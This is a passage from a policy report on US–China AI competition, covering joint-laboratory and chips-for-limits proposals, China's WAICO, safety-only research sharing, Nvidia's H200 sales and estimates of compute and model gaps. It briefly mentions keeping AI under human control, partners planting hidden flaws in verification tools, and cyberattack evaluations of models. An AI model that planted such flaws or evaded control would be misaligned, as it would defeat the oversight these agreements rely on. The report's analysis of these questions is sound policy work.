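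If the United States has eleven units of inference compute and China has one, an equal split would leave each with six, so the United States would have to give up five of its eleven, or about 45%. It could do this gradually by sending China a larger share of new production, but that would still reverse the policy it has followed since 2022.

Goldstein and Salib also leave a practical problem unresolved. Most chips that can run a model can also help to train one, so either country could use its half to build a secret competitor to the joint laboratory. The United States could switch off China's share in a crisis if the chips were in American data centres, but could not get them back if they were in China. The United States would therefore want to keep the chips at home, and China would presumably want them on its own soil for the same reason.

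The laboratory would also face private competition. The two governments would have to outspend the big American cloud companies or force them to join or slow down. Goldstein and Salib suggest that frontier AI may eventually become too expensive for anyone but states. Until then, Washington would probably have to hold back some of its most successful companies to keep the joint laboratory in first place.

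Apart from its effect on the balance of power, a laboratory owned by both countries could take longer over testing if it stayed in first place and had no close competitor. Goldstein and Salib worry that racing developers will spend less on keeping AI under human control, because each fears that caution will make it lose the race.

### Chips in exchange for limits

A less ambitious approach leaves each country with its own AI companies and makes access to the technology depend on how the country regulates them. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, took both the name and the basic bargain from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Cullen O'Keefe, who had previously worked at OpenAI, proposed that members of a new agreement make three commitments:

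- **Safety regulation.** Each member would require developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone engineer a pathogen, and would restrict the release of models that had them. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing.
- **Benefit-sharing.** The countries that gain most from AI would help the others. A recipient could choose cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved inference capacity, training for its own specialists, or cash.
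- **Nonproliferation.** Members would keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models away from countries outside the agreement.

A central organisation would write the safety standards, and each government would put them into its own law. Experts from the organisation would inspect member countries, which would also review one another. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would mean losing frontier chips and software.

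O'Keefe's plan is therefore enforced through denial. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies has a similar structure and differs mostly in emphasis. O'Keefe says more about what members would receive and how far they would have to regulate themselves.

He also warns that a member could leave the agreement and keep the benefits it had received. How serious this is depends on the form of the benefits. Nobody can recall a copied set of weights, and recovering chips from another country's territory would be nearly impossible, but the owner of a model can end cloud access to it the day a member breaks the rules. A conditional agreement is therefore safest when members rent the technology, though renting keeps them dependent on the owner. A small country with no frontier laboratory of its own may tolerate that dependence, but China would be less likely to accept it.

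Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes the institutions for a similar bargain in more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites, to certify each country's regulation and spread the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would let only certified countries import the most advanced chips. It would begin with a registry that gave every such chip a unique number. Later stages would add records of who holds each chip, random audits and features built into the chips.

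Belfield thinks chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear materials. Each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. His plan assumes that the best models will keep needing far more compute. Much better algorithms, or ways of training a model across many small sites, would make the plan less effective.

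The timetable is a bigger problem. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and he puts agreements with adversaries last, after the United States and its allies have created a joint AI project. If the American lead is only about ten months, China could have very capable AI long before anyone asked it to sign an agreement.

Any such bargain also depends on how badly China needs foreign chips. If McGuire's forecast for Huawei is right, the offer would be valuable. O'Keefe warned that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the agreement unless China was a member, and he left open whether it should be. The United States can therefore probably get more in exchange for chip access now than it could later. So far it has asked for money, and the H200 deal does not require China to regulate its frontier laboratories.

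The 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues against isolating China until it accepts the terms offered to everyone else. It contends that the chip controls have blocked an international safety regime, because worldwide rules cannot work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. It also cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

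The essay is right that rules without China would leave out some of the world's most important developers. But its claim that the chip controls rule out progress looks too strong. In September 2026, with the controls still in force, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold what they call a Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The controls may still limit what China will agree to in those talks.

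### China's own proposals

China has been building its own international AI organisation. President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang followed it with a thirteen-point action plan and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai.

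More countries have joined since, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the number of founding members at 38 in November. China was the first of them to approve the agreement. Its legislature voted to ratify it on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

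Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that WAICO could start work with only three members. Its council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum, and if it cannot reach consensus it decides by a two-thirds vote, so two countries could run the organisation until others ratified.

The agreement covers only civilian AI. Magliveras lists its functions, which include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training specialists, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source software. Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no criteria for membership. O'Keefe's bargain, by contrast, gives countries access in return for strict regulation. He had predicted that his plan might have to compete with more laissez-faire Chinese offers, and WAICO is one. A government that wants AI for its hospitals and has no frontier laboratory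 may see little reason to accept inspections if China will help without them.

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Arindrajit Basu (2026) suspects that China wants to spread its own state-centred rules. He expects it to use WAICO to build agreement among members before debates at the United Nations, and he warns that Chinese models may bring censorship wherever they run. But he also says the American government has withdrawn from several international bodies and mainly wants other countries to buy American chips and software, which gives China an opening.

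Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing. In July many signed up to join this one, though joining does not oblige them to adopt Chinese views on censorship. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a note from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists 37 members and cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half the world's territory and population. It says most members have limited technology of their own. Neither the United States nor India is a member.

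WAICO is thus mainly a way for China to share AI with countries that are not its rivals. It does not directly address the gap between China and the United States, and China can hardly offer members many frontier chips while it is short of them itself.

The Super Intelligence Dialogue is more relevant to sharing between the two rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its aims shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither step involves giving China a model or more chips.

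### Sharing only what makes AI safer

Safety-only sharing means passing on methods that prevent accidents or misuse while withholding those that add capability. It appeals to people who would never agree to a joint laboratory, because a country can want its rival's AI to be weaker but safe. A Chinese autonomous weapon that malfunctioned could start a crisis with the United States, and the failure of a widely used Chinese system could damage the world economy. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares safety-only sharing with American help to the Soviet Union in preventing unauthorised nuclear launches. RAND recommends that American experts start meeting their Chinese counterparts now, so that they already know each other if closer cooperation becomes necessary.

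The main objection is that safety methods can also make AI more capable. RAND gives several examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They can use this to make the model refuse dangerous requests or follow Communist Party ideology. Developers can also use a test of whether a model can break into computers to train it to do so. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer. These designs are especially useful to developers who are short of chips.

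Safer AI may also get more use. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. Suppose an American method halved the accident rate per use of AI systems in China's armed forces, and they responded by using such systems three times as often. The total number of accidents would rise by half, which could leave the United States worse off for sharing the method even though it worked as intended.

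One reply is that China's researchers are skilled and will discover most of these methods anyway, so secrecy only delays them. RAND accepts this but says a delay of a few months could still matter, particularly if progress at the leading laboratories became much faster. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that this has begun. But faster progress also strengthens the case for sharing. If Chinese laboratories reach dangerous capabilities sooner, they have less time to work out the safety methods on their own, and a delay of a few months might leave them without those methods when an accident is most likely.

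The better reply is that some areas of safety research are riskier to cooperate on than others. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined four areas. For each, they asked whether cooperation would push forward the most advanced AI in general, help the rival more than the country sharing, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw. This table summarises their answers.

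| Area | What rivals would work on | Main danger | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about a model or data centre | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner plants a flaw that hides cheating | Better |
| Protocols | Common rules for managing risks, reporting incidents and protecting weights | Governments shape the rules to favour their own companies | Better |
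| Infrastructure | Shared software or computing for safety research | A partner uses it to build more capable AI | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how safe they are | Tests reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Harder |

Verification is well suited to sharing because it can be limited to confirming what a country has already claimed. An inspector might check whether developers trained a model on a particular dataset without trying to find out what else they used. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft photograph their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. They suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find faults, to reduce the danger of hidden flaws.

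Evaluations are harder because a good test tries to find the most a model can do. Researchers discovered that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Such an instruction is equally useful to testers and to anyone who wants a stronger model. The problem is smaller for other subjects, since testing whether a model gives false or biased answers need not reveal anything about cyberweapons.

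These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they did not try to compare the benefits of working in each area. A topic can be low-risk because little of value changes hands. A shared definition of an "AI incident", for example, gives away no secrets, but it does not make any model safer until somebody acts on it. Work on verification is more promising because it could make larger agreements possible later. A joint laboratory or a trade of chips for limits would need reliable ways to check what the other side was doing.

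RAND would be more cautious still. Instead of technical cooperation, it prefers talks about how to manage risks, which abilities should count as warning signs, and how to report incidents. Both countries could learn from these talks. When RAND published its commentary, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting. American officials, who were still discussing how to design such a system, could have learned from China's experience without revealing anything about American models.

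American and Chinese researchers already cooperate more closely than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that scientists from these two countries work together more than those from any other pair. In 2017 China became the largest foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although most American safety research still has no foreign co-authors. A government that wanted to keep every useful safety method from China would have to restrict this work too, including research that benefits its own scientists.

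The plans for the Super Intelligence Dialogue include both the better and the riskier areas for cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues identify. An alert channel for serious incidents falls under protocols, one of the better areas. Sharing methods for testing models falls under evaluations, where the risk depends on what the two governments decide to test. Methods for detecting false answers would reveal much less than methods for measuring how well a model can attack a computer network.

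## The case for selling chips, and whether denial speeds up the rival's own chip industry

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, agrees with supporters of denial that the United States should have the best AI chips and have them first. But he wants to sell older chips to China, so that Chinese developers keep using American products and Huawei has to compete for its customers. The Trump administration adopted much of this argument in 2025.

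Nvidia has a lot of money at stake in China. It earned 20 to 25% of its revenue there before the controls, according to McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Huang has put the potential Chinese market at $50 billion a year, as Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* reports. His argument may still be right, but his financial interest is a good reason to check his figures.

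### Why sales might keep China dependent

Huang made his case at length in April 2026 in *Jensen Huang*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, when Patel asked whether Nvidia should sell to China at all. His argument starts with CUDA, the platform of tools and ready-made code that programmers use to run software on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has built it up over nearly two decades. Developers who have tuned a model for CUDA must redo much of that work before the model runs equally well on another company's chip. Huang says half the world's AI developers are in China, and he wants them to keep writing software for Nvidia's chips.

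Chinese laboratories also publish many of their models for anyone to download. A company in India or the Middle East that adopts one has a reason to buy the chips the model runs best on, whether those are Nvidia's or Huawei's. Huang therefore thinks it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. He believes similar policies drove American makers of telecommunications equipment out of most of the world.

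Sales also bring in money that Nvidia can spend on research, and they take customers from Huawei. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, made the point about Huawei in Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). He stressed that the United States was not selling China its "latest and greatest" chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting China "addicted" to American technology. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast about China policy, Jordan Schneider mentioned the further argument that China's dependence on chips made in Taiwan lowers the risk of a conflict over the island.

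Sales to China matter less for funding research when Nvidia can sell everything it makes. McGuire says the company can barely keep up with American demand and that high-bandwidth memory is scarce worldwide. A chip sold to China may then replace one sold elsewhere, leaving Nvidia's total revenue almost unchanged.

### The H20 and H200 sales

The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, reversed itself in July and settled on its share of the revenue in August. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. In September Huawei announced a new AI chip, and Sacks argued in a post that both events showed the danger of keeping American companies out of foreign markets (Benzinga, *White House AI Czar David Sacks Warns Washington Must Let US Chipmakers*, 2025). A month later Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, *Jensen Huang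 says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025).

In December Trump offered the much stronger H200. He described the deal as commercial, saying that "the United States is getting 25% of the chips" by value. The January 2026 rule capped sales and made exporters certify that Chinese sales would not delay any American order and that no military user would get the chips. That month, McGuire argued in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that the Commerce Department would rarely be able to prove such a certification false.

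Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. Nvidia restarted production and made about 250,000 more by early March. It then reportedly stopped because Beijing had not approved the imports.

The US government later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Chinese officials were reportedly telling companies that they could buy limited numbers for training models and should use Chinese chips for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

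The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. The January rule leaves the companies few places to put those chips, because it keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centres outside China.

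By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Middlemen were bringing in small numbers by indirect routes. These figures suggest that tens of thousands of licensed H200s have reached the mainland, out of more than two million ordered.

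On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the 25% tariff applied to that full amount, the American government collected about $600 million. Colette Kress, the acting chief executive after Huang's brief resignation, did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

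Huang was back in charge when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Tim Scott, its Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security.

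For most of 2026, Washington allowed the sales and Beijing blocked them. In December 2025, McGuire wrote that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, but when China was offered a better chip, it still kept most of the shipments out. Beijing may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but the simpler explanation now seems to be that it is really reluctant to depend on the United States.

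### What a million H200s would add

McGuire's January analysis is also the source of the widely repeated estimate that a million H200s would increase China's computing power by 250%. That increase is relative to the compute that China would install during 2026 using chips from its own factories. China's total compute, which includes the chips it already has, would rise by much less.

Other estimates allow a rough check. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an average of several forecasts from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. A million is about 2.6 times that, close to McGuire's figure. CNAS (2026) calculated that the January rule would allow China almost 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, more than twice the expected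 Chinese output for the year.

On the same basis, the deliveries so far have added little. If five companies received 10,000 chips each, the total would be about 13% of Huawei's expected output for the year. The 200,000 that Beijing was reportedly willing to approve would equal about half.

The chips in Hong Kong would matter much more. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, estimates in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that DeepSeek would need 280,000 H200s to match xAI's very large American data centre, Colossus 2, as it stood in March 2026. That is less than half the number in storage. IAPS also argues that American exporters could not stop the Chinese military from using the chips once they were in the country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) makes a similar point about audits, since American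 officials have little power over what happens inside China.

### Whether dependence would last

Patel mainly objected that better chips would help Chinese laboratories build dangerous models sooner. He argued that if one of them built something like Anthropic's Mythos first, the United States would gain little from the model running on Nvidia's hardware. Huang agreed that this would be bad. He answered that America should stay ahead by having more and better chips, and that researchers in the two countries should agree on what not to use AI for.

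Patel also thought two of Huang's claims did not fit together. Huang said Nvidia's chips were so good that Chinese customers would choose them over Huawei's, but also that selling them would make little difference to what China could do. Huang replied that customers without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains how Huawei gains sales when Nvidia leaves, but not why better chips would fail to make Chinese laboratories more capable. Huang said Nvidia's advantage is mainly that its chips are easier to program, but that also lets researchers get more done.

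The two men also disagreed about dependence. Patel pointed out that foreign companies sold excellent electric cars and smartphones in China for years, and Chinese brands now dominate both markets. Huang answered that programmers can't change chip brands as easily as drivers change car brands. He mentioned x86 and Arm, processor families that are hard to replace because so much software depends on them.

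The experience of American AI companies suggests that developers can switch away from Nvidia's chips. Anthropic first trained Claude on them but later moved most of its computing to chips from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind now trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) argues that Chinese laboratories could do the same, especially since their government wants them to, while the American companies switched without a government order.

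Huang is probably right that a small business in Africa or South-East Asia will use whatever works without extra effort. But the Chinese companies that matter most to an AI race, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are more like Google, which is rich and has very skilled engineers. Selling chips to them may therefore do more to protect Nvidia's position in third countries than to keep China's best laboratories dependent on Nvidia.

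CNAS also compares an AI chip to a generator rather than an electricity company, because Nvidia normally cannot turn off a chip after selling it. The United States could still refuse to sell the next generation of chips, which would hurt a laboratory that needs more compute every year. But each time Washington does this, it gives Beijing another reason to find a different supplier. American policy on the H20 changed twice between April and August 2025. By the time the better H200 was on offer, the Chinese government was willing to leave its own companies short of compute rather than let them rely on that chip.

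Prices show how scarce Nvidia's chips were in China. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan on the country's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Blackwell servers, which are illegal to export to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. Chinese companies clearly still want Nvidia's hardware, but their government decides how much of it they get.

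### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huang told Patel that China already has plenty of computing power. He said its cheap electricity, empty data centres and huge chip industry let it connect more chips to make up for their lower quality, and that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that partly supported the H200 decision, also thought China had spare computing power. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) put China's share of the world's data-centre capacity at about a quarter, against 44% for the United States.

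Most estimates of Huawei's output are much lower than Huang's. For 2025 the Commerce Department expected 200,000 Chinese AI chips, and sources familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used the top of that range for a middle forecast and doubled it for a deliberately generous one. For Nvidia he started from Huang's statement that the company would make four to five million chips in 2025, then assumed output would grow 50% a year.

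| McGuire's assumptions and results | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, middle forecast | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, generous forecast | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, generous forecast | 5% | 4% | 2% |

McGuire's middle forecast puts Huawei's output at less than 3% of Nvidia's, falling to 1% by 2027. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a similar estimate. It cites a report that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest chips in a year, which would provide under 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce.

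Quality explains most of the gap. In the generous forecast for 2026, Huawei makes 30% as many chips as Nvidia but only 4% as much computing power, so the average Nvidia chip is about seven times as powerful. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100, released in 2020. Huang said chips of this kind are "essentially Hopper", meaning equal to Nvidia's H100 and H200, but DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100. Even Huawei's chief executive said in June 2025 that the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements, according to Chinese state media cited in a December letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with China.

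Memory is a separate limit. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million AI processor dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, in 2025. But it expected Huawei to complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because the company could not get enough high-bandwidth memory. Huang said China has plenty of an older type, HBM2, and can connect more chips to compensate. Patel replied that the newest memory may be almost ten times as fast as HBM2.

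McGuire's forecast has weaknesses too. It relies on the companies' published specifications and on product plans that may change. It leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors, although he estimates that Cambricon, which also designs AI chips, would add only about 12% to Huawei's total. His generous case would have to underestimate Huawei by a very large factor for Huawei to come close to Nvidia.

Cheap electricity lets China run inefficient chips, as Huang says, but China still needs enough chips to run. Spare power makes imported chips more useful to China, since its companies could plug them in at once. Prices would probably not have tripled if Chinese companies had enough of the kind of compute they wanted.

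### Whether the controls built China's chip industry

Huang also says that the controls "accelerated their chip industry". He points out that Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese market, Huawei has had a record year and several Chinese chip companies have gone public. All of this followed the controls, but it is harder to say how much of it they caused.

China was trying to build its own chip industry before the 2022 rules. In 2014 the government set up a national fund to invest in chip companies, and a year later its Made in China 2025 plan made semiconductors a priority. American restrictions also began earlier. The first Trump administration started limiting China's access to chipmaking equipment, and it cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Comparing China before and after October 2022 would therefore miss some of the effect of earlier American pressure, and would attribute to the 2022 rules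 some growth that Beijing had already planned.

Worldwide demand for AI would probably have produced some of Huawei's growth even without the controls. Nvidia said it was doubling production in 2025, though it had no protection from foreign competitors. Some of that growth at Huawei also depended on foreign manufacturing, because TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, in violation of the controls.

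Huawei could not make enough chips for the customers it already had, so gaining Nvidia's customers did not immediately increase its output. Its factories need better machines and more memory, and American controls restrict both. Higher prices and guaranteed orders can pay for research and new factories, but those take years to increase output.

Software can change faster than chip manufacturing. When Nvidia's chips are unavailable, Chinese programmers have to make their models work on Huawei's, and the tools they write remain useful afterwards. Huang says the controls forced China's AI developers to concentrate on domestic chips. His argument is more convincing for software than for manufacturing, because a laboratory can adapt its code without an EUV machine.

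Selling chips would reverse these effects only if Beijing allowed the sales. In 2026 it reserved much of the inference market for Chinese chips even though American ones were available. That protected Huawei's hold on its customers more reliably than the American controls had, because Washington can lift its own controls but not Beijing's. Huang's supporters can reply that Beijing became this wary of American chips only after years of American restrictions. If so, lifting the restrictions now might not restore China's earlier dependence on those chips.

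### How both sides can be right

Supporters of denial focus mostly on the next few years, and Huang on the years after that. A simple example shows how they could both be right. Suppose Chinese factories make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in the first year, and their output grows by 60% a year without imports. If the United States sells China a million H200s every year, competition cuts that growth to 30%. These growth rates are invented. The table shows the results in millions of H200s.

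| Year | Added that year, no imports | Added that year, with imports | Total so far, no imports | Total so far, with imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.66 | 2.01 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 2.56 | 2.11 | 6.17 | 8.53 |
| 7 | 6.54 | 2.88 | 16.80 | 13.86 |

Denial leaves China with much less computing power at first. By the fifth year China is adding more each year than it would have with imports, and by the seventh it has more in total. In this example, denial works if the most important advances in AI come within five years, even though it builds up China's chip industry, but it may backfire if the competition lasts for decades.

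The result depends heavily on how much sales would slow Chinese chipmakers. If their output grew by 60% either way, imports would give China a million more chips a year and the lines would never cross. Huawei's production limits and Beijing's import policy suggest that the slowing effect is now small. On that evidence, selling large numbers of H200s would help Chinese AI in the short term but do little to hold back Huawei. The controls on chipmaking machines also matter more than the example shows, because they limit how fast Chinese output can grow whether or not Nvidia sells to China.

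In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a compromise that would let China buy only chips slightly better than the best it can make in useful numbers, and would hold its total computing power to 10% of the American level. Nvidia could then keep offering Chinese customers better chips than Huawei's, but China could not buy enough of them to match American computing power. A tenfold advantage would give a lead of just under ten months if effective compute grew 17-fold a year, by the formula used earlier for an 11-fold advantage. That is almost the same lead as under much stricter denial.

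The H200 goes well beyond that limit, since Huawei does not plan to release a more powerful chip until the end of 2027. The proposal would also be difficult to administer. Officials would need to know how many good chips China can make, but estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 400,000, and McGuire then doubled the top figure to be safe. They would also have to count the chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad to enforce the 10% cap. Beijing would still have to let its companies buy the chips.

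## How far denial has slowed Chinese AI

By most counts the United States has seven to fourteen times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by well under a year. People who think the controls work tend to cite the chip gap, while those who think they have failed tend to cite the models. Chips affect models through usable compute, the amount of work Chinese developers can get done. That depends on how well their chips perform together, how the country divides them up, and how many more it can rent abroad.

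### The gap in chips

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, used customs records and production data to track where AI chips have gone. In *Geopolitics of AI*, it estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

The gap is wider when computing power is counted by owner. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been shrinking. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%.

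Analysts usually express these totals in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This lets them add up different chips, but peak speed doesn't account for memory, the links between chips or software quality.

The gap between the largest Chinese and American sites is even wider than the gap between the national totals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which bases its estimate on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

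China's total is the least certain of these numbers, mainly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China, which would make the total about two million. But the range for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total could be from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million.

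### The gap in usable compute

Nobody can observe usable compute directly, so analysts have to model it. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, compared Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The GB300 has about twice the memory and about five times the raw speed. One GB300 does as much inference as three to five of the Huawei chips and as much training as eight to ten.

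The gap is wider in training because the chips have to work in step, so one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others. Cunningham assumed that Huawei's chips make progress for only 40 to 75% of a training run, and that they reach 30% of their peak speed during that time. If a chip with a fifth of the GB300's peak speed does an eighth to a tenth as much training, then a count based on peak speed overstates the training capacity of Huawei's chips relative to the GB300 by about 60 to 100%.

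The correction applies only to the Chinese-made chips in China's stock. Chinese developers still have many Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI expected them to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

China also divides its compute among more companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in 2026 that the United States has perhaps three companies building base models while China has "far too many", according to The Low Down's (2026) translation of a transcript. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. According to minutes of the same meeting, DeepSeek had about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips and had got comparable results with around a twentieth of the computing power of the leading American companies (Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing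 Resources*). The gap for a single laboratory may therefore be closer to twentyfold than sevenfold.

The count of chips in China excludes those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Singapore, so it understates how many they can use.

### The gap in models

To express a model gap in months, a tester finds when American models first reached the level of a new Chinese one. That date can be unclear because scores jump with each new release. Suppose American models scored 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 104 in June. The gap is five months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, and one month if measured from the May model, which it has not matched. A straight line between the two American scores gives about three and a half months. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 describes these three methods in the essay *Have Chinese AI Models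 Caught Up to the US Frontier?* but prefers fitting a smooth curve.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that the model did worse in CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report.

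The next Chinese model CAISI assessed, GLM-5.2, did better. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released it on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those dates imply gaps of six and four months. CAISI puts the results of many tests on one scale by jointly estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A model 400 points higher on that scale has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

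Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, released Kimi K3 in July. In a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). The best American models also built attacks that took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none. These results were preliminary and covered only cyber skills.

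| What the tester compared | Tester | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
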